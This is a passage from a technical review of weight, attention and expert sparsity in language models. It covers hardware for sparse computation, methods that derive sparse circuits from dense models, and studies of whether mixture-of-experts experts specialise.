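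For interpretability, 2:4 sparsity leaves far too many connections, since a neuron with 4,096 inputs can keep 2,048 of them. But a much sparser matrix can use the same hardware. If 1% of the weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix are nonzero and randomly placed, only about 17 of its 4.2 million groups of four will break the 2:4 rule. The chip still processes two positions in every group, so it saves only half the work instead of 99%. Gao and colleagues found that 2:4 sparsity gave some improvement, mainly when between 1% and 50% of the weights were nonzero, but generally less than a doubling.

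### Whole blocks of zeros

A program can save much more if the zeros fill whole blocks. It skips the empty blocks and multiplies the others as small dense matrices. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI released GPU code for such matrices, and later systems built on the idea. *MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) notes that multiplication with large enough blocks can come close to a GPU's full speed. In the paper's tests on an A100, tiles of 128 by 128 did at least as well as the other sizes.

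Scattered zeros rarely fill a large block. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 1,024 blocks of 128 by 128. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the positions are random, each block has about 16 nonzero weights on average. The chance that a given block has none is less than one in ten million, so the program has no blocks to skip.

Smaller blocks are more often empty. About 77% of 16-by-16 blocks would contain only zeros, and skipping them would reduce the arithmetic by a factor of 4.4. However, smaller blocks make it harder to keep the tensor cores busy, and Hazy Research says the hardware is poorly suited to blocks smaller than 16 by 16.

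A designer can also require block-shaped zeros from the start of training. But then a neuron with any connections in a 128 by 128 block takes input from all 128 neighbouring channels, whether or not they are related.

### Experts and the tokens they drop

Mixtures of experts skip whole sub-networks. Each expert is an ordinary dense MLP, so the tensor cores can run it at full speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

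The difficulty is that the router may send many tokens to one expert and few to another. GPU software was fastest at multiplying batches of matrices with identical shapes, so earlier systems gave each expert a fixed number of places:

capacity = (tokens / experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 160 places. If the router sends 200 tokens to one expert, the system drops 40 of them, so they skip the layer and continue along the residual stream unchanged. If another expert gets only 60 tokens, the system fills the other 100 places with padding and computes those too.

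Dropping tokens noticeably reduces quality. Gale and colleagues replaced each MLP in a small transformer with 64 experts and sent each token to one of them. With a capacity factor of 1, this lowered the loss by 0.15. Enough capacity to keep every token lowered it by 0.26 instead, but more than doubled the arithmetic in the expert layers. They also cite models that would need a capacity factor of 11 to avoid dropping any tokens.

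Dropping tokens also hurts interpretability. Whether an expert processes a token can depend on how many other tokens in the batch the router has sent to that expert, so an explanation based only on the token's own text may be incomplete.

MegaBlocks avoids the problem by computing all the experts in one large matrix multiplication whose zeros fall in blocks. Each expert gets as many blocks as its tokens require. In the example above, with blocks of 128 tokens, the expert with 200 tokens gets two blocks and the one with 60 gets one. A little padding remains, but the system drops no tokens. Gale and colleagues report training up to 40% faster than with Tutel, a leading system for mixtures of experts, and up to 2.4 times as fast as with dense transformers.

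Experts still need large batches. At a width of 4,096, each expert needs about 345 tokens to keep an H100 busy. If a layer sends each token to one of 64 experts, the batch therefore has to contain about 22,000 tokens.

### Attention to selected tokens

The table of attention weights can also contain zeros. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, which greatly reduces the computation needed for long texts. Which ones it uses changes from token to token, so the program has to select them quickly as well as skip the rest.

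*Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, selects blocks of 64 consecutive tokens instead of single tokens. GPUs read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data, and Yuan and colleagues also observed that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar attention scores. The model first compares each token with summaries of overlapping 32-token stretches of the earlier text. It uses the results to choose 16 blocks to read in full, and also reads the latest 512 tokens.

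For a text of 65,536 tokens, that comes to

4,096 summaries + 16 × 64 chosen tokens + 512 recent tokens = 5,632

which is 11.6 times fewer than ordinary attention reads. Yuan and colleagues expect generation to speed up by about the same factor, since it mostly depends on how much the chip reads from memory. On A100 chips, they measured attention running 9 times as fast forwards and 6 times as fast backwards. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the sparse version also had a slightly higher average score on general benchmarks, 45.6% compared with 44.3%.

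DeepSeek's next design selected individual tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called an indexer scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a text of 131,072 tokens. This can still run efficiently because all the heads share the same selection and stored entries, so the chip fetches each entry once and uses it for every head. The model performed about as well as the previous version, which used ordinary attention.

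DeepSeek-V4 made the pattern coarser again by combining stored entries before selecting among them in some of its layers. *StreamIndex* (2026) reports that these layers compress the entries by a factor of four and select 512 or 1,024 of the combined entries for each token. For a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek estimates that its larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache.

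The indexer has become a bottleneck because it still has to score the whole text. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) finds that in long texts the indexer takes up more of the generation time than the attention itself. It proposes reusing the selection from an earlier layer to avoid this delay.

Sparse attention helps interpretability a little, because a researcher can rule out any token that a layer didn't select. But when all heads share one selection, the researcher can't tell from it which head used which token. Combining several tokens into one entry also makes it harder to trace information to a particular word.

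### Chips designed for sparse networks

Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. It has about 900,000 small cores, each with its own memory, which together supply data about 6,000 times as fast as an H100's main memory. This removes much of the delay in fetching scattered weights. Cerebras says the chip supports any pattern of zeros and claims nearly the full theoretical speedup when training models with at least 70% zeros. The theoretical speedup at 70% zeros is 3.3 times. *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024), a paper from Cerebras and the software company Neural Magic, supports the speedup claim with measurements on one large matrix multiplication.

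Cerebras's wafer-scale chip is difficult to compare with a GPU. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the chip's advertised peak speed is for sparse matrices, and that Cerebras hasn't published the dense equivalent. Zheng, Zeng and colleagues ran models with 50–60% zeros on an earlier version of the chip and got 1.7 times the output of one A100 (*Enabling Unstructured Sparse Fine-Tuning and Inference for Foundation Models on Wafer-Scale Engine*). But this compares an entire wafer with a single GPU, so it doesn't show that the wafer is more efficient.

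The software also limits the savings. Cerebras's PyTorch interface stores the whole matrix, including the zeros, with a mask that marks where the zeros are, according to *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026). A model with 70% zeros still has 300 nonzero weights per thousand, compared with one per thousand in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

Extropic, another American company, avoids any-to-any wiring by fixing the connections in the chip. Its Z1 chip computes with units that switch randomly between two states, and each unit connects to 16 others. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes transformer-like models designed for the chip, in which each output has only four incoming connections. The company claims these models use less than a hundredth of the energy of an H100, but it calls the study preliminary, and the energy figures are estimates. A second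 chip also has to do the operations that Z1 can't.

Four connections per output is about as sparse as Gao and colleagues' models. But their training method determined which connections to keep, while Z1 allows only connections between units that the chip already links. A network on Z1 might therefore have to pass information through several intermediate units, which could make its circuits longer and harder to follow.

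### Fine zeros for people, coarse zeros for chips

The patterns that run fastest leave each neuron with the most connections. The table shows this for a layer with 4,096 channels.

| Pattern | What the chip can skip | Channels read by a connected neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered, 0.1% nonzero | Single weights, without tensor cores | About 4 |
| 2:4 | Two weights in every four | Up to 2,048 |
| Blocks of 128 by 128 | 16,384 weights at a time | At least 128 |
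| Experts | Whole sub-networks | 4,096 |

Gao and colleagues found their small circuits in models with scattered zeros, where a researcher can follow a neuron's few connections one by one. Expert layers save far more time, but a neuron inside an active expert is as densely connected as one in an ordinary transformer. This comparison draws on separate projects. A fairer test would train models with scattered, block-shaped and expert-sized zeros to the same loss, then measure their circuits in the same way.

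Gao and colleagues are also interested in mixture-of-experts models whose experts have sparse weights. A GPU could skip most experts on each token, but within the active ones it would still have to multiply by the zeros or compute without its tensor cores.

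## Making a trained dense model sparser

Weight-sparse models take a lot of compute partly because researchers have to train them from scratch. Efficient dense models already exist, so several teams have tried to derive sparse structures from them. Some describe the dense model with a sparse one, while others change its weights or replace its matrices with sparse approximations. These methods try to simplify a model's connections, whereas sparse autoencoders simplify its activations.

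### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues leave the dense model unchanged and train a weight-sparse model beside it. Connections called bridges join the two models' residual streams before each attention step and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which maps the dense model's stream to the sparse model's, and a decoder, which maps the sparse model's stream back to the dense model's. Both are linear, except that the encoder also sets all but its largest outputs to zero. A bridge is much like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's channels.

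The sparse model learns to predict text as usual, and three added losses tie it to the dense model. One penalises errors in translation:

Σᵢ [ NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ) ]

Here dᵢ and sᵢ are the dense and sparse streams at point i, fᵢ is the encoder, and gᵢ is the decoder. NMSE is the squared error divided by the size of the target.

The other two losses are computed by running part of each model. In one, the dense model processes the text up to some point, the encoder translates its stream, and the sparse model does the rest. In the other, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Both losses use KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the resulting predictions are from the dense model's own. This pushes each sparse layer to do roughly the same work as the corresponding dense layer.

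Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense parts would work. A four-layer model has eight parts (four attention steps and four MLPs), which gives 256 mixtures. Gao and colleagues train only on mixtures that switch between the sparse and dense models once.

They then tested whether changing one readable channel in the sparse model could steer the dense model. They measured the difference in the channel's value between two contrasting prompts, used the decoder to translate that difference into a change across the dense model's channels, and added the change at a strength between 0 and 1.

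In one test, the channel tracked whether a string had opened with a single or double quote. On a prompt containing a double-quoted string, the change sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing it with a single quote. The other test used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues gave the model the line `return True` and pushed the channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

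Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary. They chose both channels by hand, and both tests used the same four-layer dense model. The results show that researchers can use the bridges to find directions that influence the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps as the sparse one. For larger models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves an important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, because covering everything a leading model does would take too much computing.

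### Closing most attention connections

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, continue training the dense model itself so that each attention head reads from far fewer tokens. They aim to make the model easier to interpret, whereas the sparse attention designs in the previous section save time on long texts.

Each head gets a gate for every pair of tokens. The gate opens with a probability that depends on how well the query matches the key. The head computes its usual attention weights, then multiplies each one by 1 if the gate is open or 0 if it is closed. The gates are necessary because ordinary attention weights can become tiny but never exactly zero. Training minimises

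expected number of open gates + λ × (loss − target loss)

The program raises λ when the loss is above the target and lowers it when the loss is below. In effect, it closes gates until the predictions start to get worse.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per text | Loss before | Loss after | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 512 | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

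In the sparse GPT-2, an average head has fewer than ten open connections across a 64-token text, so most tokens receive nothing from most heads. The sparse OLMo's benchmark scores stayed close to the original's. However, the comparison may understate the performance lost to sparsity, because the original models didn't get the same amount of extra training. The texts were also short, and Draye and colleagues say that tasks needing dense or long-range attention require more study.

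The researchers measured circuits by ranking heads by their effect on the answer, then counting how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. Their circuits were also 5.4 to 97 times smaller when measured in edges, where an edge is one head reading from one token to another. A large drop in edges is expected, since training had closed more than 99% of them. The drop in heads is smaller but more informative, because a model could close most of its connections and still spread a task over just as many heads.

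In a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. The one exception was the task of choosing a year later than a given one, where the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original when the researchers used a single ranking for all examples. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different examples.

Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace how features influence each other. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2 and examined which heads carried each connection between features. In the sparse model, 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of an average connection, and the computation took minutes instead of hours. But the method doesn't make the MLPs sparse, so it does little to address their polysemantic neurons directly.

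### Splitting each matrix in two

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each dense matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Replacing a weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, puts a row of new units between its inputs and outputs. Each unit reads a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. For example, a 4 by 4 matrix of ones has 16 connections, but a single unit with four reads and four writes computes the same outputs with eight. A researcher can then ablate these units one at a time, as with neurons.

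A program chooses A and B to minimise the error in the matrix's output on a small sample of text, with a fixed limit on nonzero entries. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2, fitting A and B on 16,384 tokens raised the model's loss by less than 0.001. To reach a similar loss, transcoders used about two million tokens, and a modified version of the weight-splitting method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* used about four million. On one matrix of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the new method used 2,048 tokens and the others used 67 to 200 million.

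The circuits also had fewer edges. In one test on the later-year task, a sparser version of the method needed 12,303 edges to preserve the model's performance, compared with 184,320 for a transcoder. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 edges because it connects to every input and output, while a unit in the sparser version has 768 on average. This difference accounts for a factor of about five in the 15-fold gap, and the remaining factor of three comes from using fewer units.

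Even 768 connections per unit are too many for a person to follow, and the version with the lower loss has twice as many. These units are therefore much less sparse than the neurons in Gao and colleagues' models. When Yan and colleagues replaced a whole MLP instead of one matrix, the results were mixed, and transcoders did as well or better in several comparisons.

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, leaving about 32% as many nonzero weights. The errors accumulated, and the loss rose to 3.90. They then trained the nonzero weights while keeping their positions fixed, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. The replacement used 21 million, not counting GPT-2's original training. Nonzero weights are hundreds of times more common in both models than in Gao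 and colleagues' sparsest models, so the result doesn't show that a dense model can be made that sparse with little additional training.

### Concentrating one behaviour

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) retrains a model to make one chosen behaviour depend on fewer connections. The training keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added weights called an adapter.

The program estimates how much each connection matters and removes the least important 30%. It then trains the adapter until the remaining circuit's predictions match the original model's. If accuracy on the task falls by more than five percentage points, or perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on a mixed set of other texts rises by more than 5%, the program undoes the cut and tries a smaller one. It repeats this until no further cut stays within both limits.

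Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours on eight models with up to four billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The main baseline was EAP-IG, which searches for circuits without changing the model. The condensed circuits were smaller than EAP-IG's in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The reduction was about 18-fold for identifying the recipient in a sentence with two names and for continuing a repeated pattern, 5.1-fold for matching a verb to its subject, and 2.7-fold for completing the documentation of a Python function.

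Retraining accounts for most of this gain, since the same search without the adapter found circuits 7.4 times larger on average. Pruning in small steps also mattered. When the program pruned directly to the final size, it failed on all seven of the smallest circuits, even with four times as many training steps as a normal round.

A computer can test every subset of the connections in a small circuit. Thirteen connections have 8,192 subsets, but 400 have 2⁴⁰⁰, which is too many to test. Senthil Kumar ran this test on the 19 circuits that were small enough. Eleven failed if they lost any connection, and the other eight each contained at least one smaller circuit that worked.

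These sizes aren't comparable with the nine edges in Gao and colleagues' quote circuit, because each of those edges is a single weight, while the edges here connect whole attention heads and MLPs. Even a circuit with three such edges can contain millions of dense weights that nobody has explained.

### What the methods cost

| Method | Dense model | Cost to produce | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
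| Bridges | Unchanged, with a sparse model as its description | Training a whole sparse model and its bridges | Unchanged for the dense model |
| Sparse attention | Changed | About 14 days, on one H100 for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo | Still computes every attention score |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Replaced for analysis | 21 million tokens for all of GPT-2's layers | A third more arithmetic if the chip processes the zeros |
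| Circuit Condensation | Changed by an adapter | Median of 3 hours on one A100 per behaviour | The adapter adds about 1–2% more parameters |

Bridges probably take the most compute, because weight-sparse models need so much to train. Sparse Weight Decomposition takes little compute, but it leaves about a third of the weights nonzero, too many for a GPU to save time by skipping the zeros. The lack of a speedup matters little if researchers use the replacement only to study the original.

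Circuit Condensation is practical for one behaviour, but each new behaviour needs another run. Condensing one behaviour left the circuits for the other three about the same size. The model also lost some general ability, with perplexity on held-out ordinary text rising by a median of 9% and by about 70% in the worst case.

### Does the sparse version still describe the original?

All four methods produce a model that differs from the original dense one, even when its predictions are nearly the same. An explanation only has to fit the changed model if people deploy that model, but if they keep the original, researchers also have to show that the two work similarly inside. Matching predictions are not enough to show this, as Drori's pruned circuits demonstrated.

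Gao and colleagues intervened on the original model only in the two steering tests. Draye and colleagues compared losses and benchmark scores, and trained the sparse model to match the original's predictions. Neither step constrains how the sparse model computes its answers. In a small demonstration, they trained one ordinary and one sparse model to add two-digit numbers. Both gave correct answers, but the ordinary model spread information across many tokens, while the sparse one attended to the matching digits and then to the carry. Encouraging sparsity may therefore lead a model to adopt a simpler method instead of revealing the one it already had.

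Yan and colleagues checked the outputs of individual matrices and the predictions of the whole model, but they scored each circuit against the replacement it came from, not the original. The full GPT-2 replacement may also differ from GPT-2 in how it works, because its final training rewarded correct predictions of the text instead of agreement with GPT-2. They acknowledge that a matrix can have many sparse factorisations, and that the units may change with the sample text or the starting point. They describe their circuits as explanations specific to a task and a procedure.

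Senthil Kumar made the most thorough comparison. Across all runs, the condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. Its connections also mattered in the original model. The circuit that EAP-IG found there contained a median of 100% of them, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size.

One result suggests that condensation also changes the mechanism. According to an earlier published account of GPT-2's circuit for identifying the recipient, certain heads send later heads a signal marking which name to ignore. When Senthil Kumar altered that signal, the predicted change in the answer occurred 93% of the time in the condensed circuit, but only 64.5% of the time in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit also lacks three of the eight known backup heads, which take over when the main heads fail. Retraining may have made the behaviour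 easier to explain by removing some of the original model's alternative routes.

The circuits also depend on how researchers disable the other connections. Senthil Kumar replaced their values with ones from a contrasting prompt, which can hide steps common to both prompts. With average values instead, two of the documentation circuits got every answer wrong. Circuits from the unmodified models were similarly fragile when the search had removed a comparable share of connections.

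## Mixture-of-experts models: whether efficient sparsity is also readable

Companies adopted mixture-of-experts models at full scale to save computation, so any gain in interpretability is an added benefit. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that routing does make models somewhat more interpretable. The neurons inside an expert are probably easier to interpret than those in a dense model, but researchers disagree about whether a whole expert has a single purpose.

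### How the router handles one token

In an MoE layer with N experts, the router is a matrix R with one row per expert. It computes a score for each expert, s = Rx, where x holds the token's channels. In a typical design it keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights g that sum to one. The layer's output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

The weight is zero for every expert outside the top k.

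Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The router keeps the two experts with the highest scores and gives the first a weight of e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73, and the second 0.27. The output is 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x). The same word in another sentence has different channel values, so the router may send it to different experts.

These are the sizes of four open models that researchers often study:

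| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Neurons per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B (Mistral) | 8 | 2 (25%) | 14,336 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 32 | 4 (12.5%) | 2,880 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 64 | 8 (12.5%) | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 128 | 8 (6.25%) | 768 |

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest untrained. Designers therefore often add a load-balancing penalty to the loss:

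α N (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α is a small constant. With four experts and one active per token, the penalty is α if all four get equal use and 4α if one expert gets every token. The penalty depends only on how many tokens each expert gets, not on what the tokens mean, which may explain some of the odd combinations of topics researchers have found in experts.

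### Less superposition in a toy model

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extends Elhage and colleagues' toy experiments to networks in which a router selects which experts compress and rebuild each input.

In one test, a dense network with six dimensions represented 10 of 20 concepts. An MoE with six dimensions split evenly among three experts represented eight. In the dense network any concept could interfere with any other, but in the MoE a concept could interfere only with others in the same expert.

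A larger test used 100 concepts and gave every network 20 dimensions in total:

| Network | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Dimensions used on each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense network packed the most concepts into each dimension. Networks with more experts packed in fewer, approaching one concept per dimension, where superposition is no longer needed. But the dense network rebuilt its inputs more accurately however rare the concepts were, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The dense network's advantage probably comes partly from using four or five times as many dimensions on each input.

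Chaudhari and colleagues call a network more monosemantic when it has less superposition, which isn't quite the usual meaning. Concepts stored at right angles don't interfere, but each can still be spread over several neurons. The toy result therefore concerns interference and doesn't establish that single neurons are readable.

They also tested whether experts organise themselves around particular concepts. When they set the router's starting weights so that each expert began with its own concepts, the experts tended to represent the most important of those without superposition. In 100 networks with ten experts each, about 67% of experts represented at least one concept this way, compared with 54% after a random start. With the concept-based start, the router always chose such an expert when its concept was the only one present, whereas with a random start it did so 67% of the time for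 experts with one concept free of superposition. The experts' organisation around concepts therefore depends partly on a starting point that large models don't normally have.

The concepts in these experiments also occur independently of one another, unlike related concepts such as Java and web programming. The toy model therefore can't show whether an expert in a language model would represent related concepts or unrelated ones.

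### Cleaner neurons in real models

Herbst and colleagues compared six MoE models with six dense ones, using the k-sparse probes described earlier. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX fractions, loops in code and capital letters. They scored each probe with F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

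In the MoE models, a probe using one neuron often identified a concept almost as well as a probe using 64. Dense models with a similar number of active parameters did worse on nearly every concept, and the gap was largest when the probe could use only one neuron. MoE models with sparser routing scored better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 6% of its experts on each token, did noticeably better than Mixtral, which uses 25%. These models also differ in training data and expert size, so sparser routing may not be the only cause.

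Part of the MoE models' advantage may come from how Herbst and colleagues selected tokens. They probed each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. Suppose a neuron would respond to both loops and spices, but the router never sends spices to its expert. The neuron would then appear to respond only to loops. This is partly fair because the neuron never runs on spices and so never confuses the two. But the router has already done some of the sorting, and loops that it sent to other experts don't lower the probe's score.

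Filtering can also make the task easier by unbalancing the examples. Herbst and colleagues balanced their examples before filtering, so that half contained the concept. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain it, a probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 of 2 × 0.9 / (1 + 0.9), or 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample.

They also kept only the best layer for each concept and, in MoE models, the best expert. This gave them 6,144 experts across 48 layers to choose from in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only 36 layers in the dense Qwen3-4B. A sample of 5,000 tokens gives each Qwen3 expert about 312 tokens on average, 78 of them for testing. If the best expert is the one with the highest test score, some experts will be selected partly by chance. Even without this effect, the best neuron for a concept is weak evidence about a typical neuron.

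Total size doesn't explain why OLMoE-1B-7B has clearly cleaner neurons than the dense OLMo-7B. Both models have about seven billion parameters, though OLMoE uses only about one billion on each token. Matching total size matters because MoE models store many more parameters than dense models with the same number of active ones, and that extra capacity alone might make their neurons cleaner.

However, the comparison keeps the token filter and the choice of the best expert. It uses the best of 1,024 experts for OLMoE and the best of 32 layers for OLMo-7B. OLMoE also has about 1.05 million neurons to search, while OLMo-7B has about 352,000. The two models also learned from different mixtures of text. A stricter test would score both on all tokens and count an expert's neurons as zero whenever the expert doesn't run. The toy model gives good reason to expect experts to have cleaner neurons, but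 the size of the advantage in real models is uncertain.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then argued that an entire expert can be a readable unit. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write a one-sentence label for every expert in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they gave it 20 passages in which the expert had changed the residual stream most, along with the words the expert made more likely. Gemini 3 Flash also scored the labels, using each one to tell ten new passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were.

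Most labels scored above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, another continues chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and one in Qwen3 handles Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks, rather than covering broad subjects or simply detecting particular tokens.

To check the labels, the researchers wrote new sentences from them and measured how much each expert raised the score of the expected next word. The expert was usually among the eight largest contributors in its layer. OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so this mostly confirms that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped it 80% of the time, but an average expert would be skipped 87.5% of the time anyway. The support for the labels therefore comes from the router selecting an expert more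 often on sentences written for it than on sentences written for others, and not from the 80% figure alone.

Herbst and colleagues also sorted the model's vocabulary into groups, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far each expert's output differed from its layer's average. In late layers the difference was largest with the finest groups, which they take as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. However, merging groups hides differences, so finer groups usually produce a larger difference on this kind of measure even if the expert hasn't changed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against broad specialists.

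The main problem with the labels is that they are based on the passages where an expert is most active. Herbst and colleagues drew each expert's examples from its top 40 passages out of about 62,500, which can miss some of what the expert does. One label that failed described an OLMoE expert as finishing common abbreviations, because the expert completed "i.e." in 11 of its 20 passages. The other passages included the starts of words such as "jungle", file paths and web addresses.

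### The same experts for every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found little sign that mixture-of-experts models use different experts for different subjects. They ran OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine areas such as mathematics, law and biology. For each area, they averaged the router's probabilities and listed the most-used experts.

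On average, the expert lists for two areas shared about 87% of their combined members. In a typical layer, a "standing committee" of one to five experts ranked near the top in almost every area, and some committees received up to 70% of the router's total weight. Words such as "which" and "the" repeatedly activated committee members, while technical terms went to a changing set of other experts.

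The method may exaggerate the sharing, because Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, when the model is about to choose an answer, whatever the subject. The committee may therefore specialise in answering multiple-choice questions.

They partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. Small committees appeared again and received 12–66% of the router's weight, but their members were often different. In 6 of the 14 layers reported, the web-text committee shared no experts with the exam committee. This suggests that a few experts dominate at a given position in a given kind of text, but not that the same few dominate everywhere.

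Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested whether the committee mattered. Disabling it in any one of the three layers they highlight reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The committee is clearly important for these questions. However, they didn't disable randomly chosen experts for comparison, and removing the experts with the most weight would probably do more damage than removing others, even if the committee had no special role.

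### Routing follows the residual stream

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain shared experts through the router's mathematics. The router only multiplies the token's channels by a matrix, so for two tokens with channel values x and x′,

‖Rx − Rx′‖ ≤ ‖R‖ ‖x − x′‖

where ‖R‖ is the most that R can stretch any difference. Tokens with similar channel values therefore get similar scores and usually go to the same experts. The reverse doesn't hold. A router compresses thousands of channels into perhaps 64 scores, so two very different tokens can still get the same ones.

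A committee could form if all tokens share a large component, because that component pushes them towards the same experts. A load-balancing penalty works against this. Suppose the common component adds 3 to one expert's score and nothing to the others, so that most tokens go to that expert. The penalty pushes the router to change its weights until the component adds about the same amount to every score, so that it no longer affects which expert is chosen. In gpt-oss-20b, which had a load-balancing penalty, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the router suppressed the common component in deep layers.

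Expert use often doesn't match what people consider similar. One study ran many language models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems through three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem written by two different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as solutions to different problems written by the same model. Routing therefore depended on how a solution was written as well as on the problem.

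In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts while the model was reading them, but the patterns separated once the model began answering the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the deepest layers were already preparing the standard opening of a response. Researchers who analyse only the end of a prompt, as in the standing committee study, could mistake this overlap for a permanent lack of specialisation.

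Experts can overlap without being interchangeable. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) examined which directions in the residual stream each expert's tokens occupy in six models. The directions for different experts overlapped heavily, but the experts the router chose always matched the token better than other experts with similar workloads. In tests on three of the models, adding the lower-ranked experts improved predictions in 24 of 39 comparisons and had no clear effect in the rest.

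These studies are mainly evidence against the idea that each expert specializes in one school subject, which Herbst and colleagues also reject. Experts could still have describable tasks. An expert that closes brackets would be useful in many subjects, and the usefulness of one that continues a particular style of proof would depend on who wrote the solution.

### Experts with several unrelated purposes

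*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) challenges the claim about narrow tasks more directly. It argues that experts have "superposed specialisation", meaning that each one handles several specific but unrelated things. For example, one expert activates on C++ preprocessor directives and also on herbs and spices.

They trained SAEs on OLMoE and used existing ones for gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they picked the 20 SAE features that did most to make the router choose it. A language model described each feature, and a program sorted the descriptions into about 50 topic clusters. If an expert covered one coherent domain, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. If the features were random, they would fall into about

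50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) = 16.6

clusters. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, each in one late layer. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but much closer to a random mixture than to a single topic.

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons for the mixture. One is that concepts interfere least when they rarely occur together, as in superposition. Spices seldom appear in code, so an expert can use the same neurons for spices and preprocessor directives with little interference. Two kinds of preprocessor directive would interfere more because they often appear together.

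The other reason is load balancing. Suppose a training batch contains 8,000 tokens, 7,000 of them code, and the layer has eight experts with one active per token. Balancing the load equally gives each expert 1,000 tokens, so at least seven experts have to process code. If the next batch is mostly recipes, those experts have to process recipes too.

This argument is stronger for small batches. OLMoE's batches had four million tokens, which would normally include many topics. But some programs balance the load within smaller parts of a batch, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite earlier work in which this removed the differences in expert use between topics. Lasy and colleagues didn't train models with and without either pressure, so both explanations are plausible but unconfirmed in these models.

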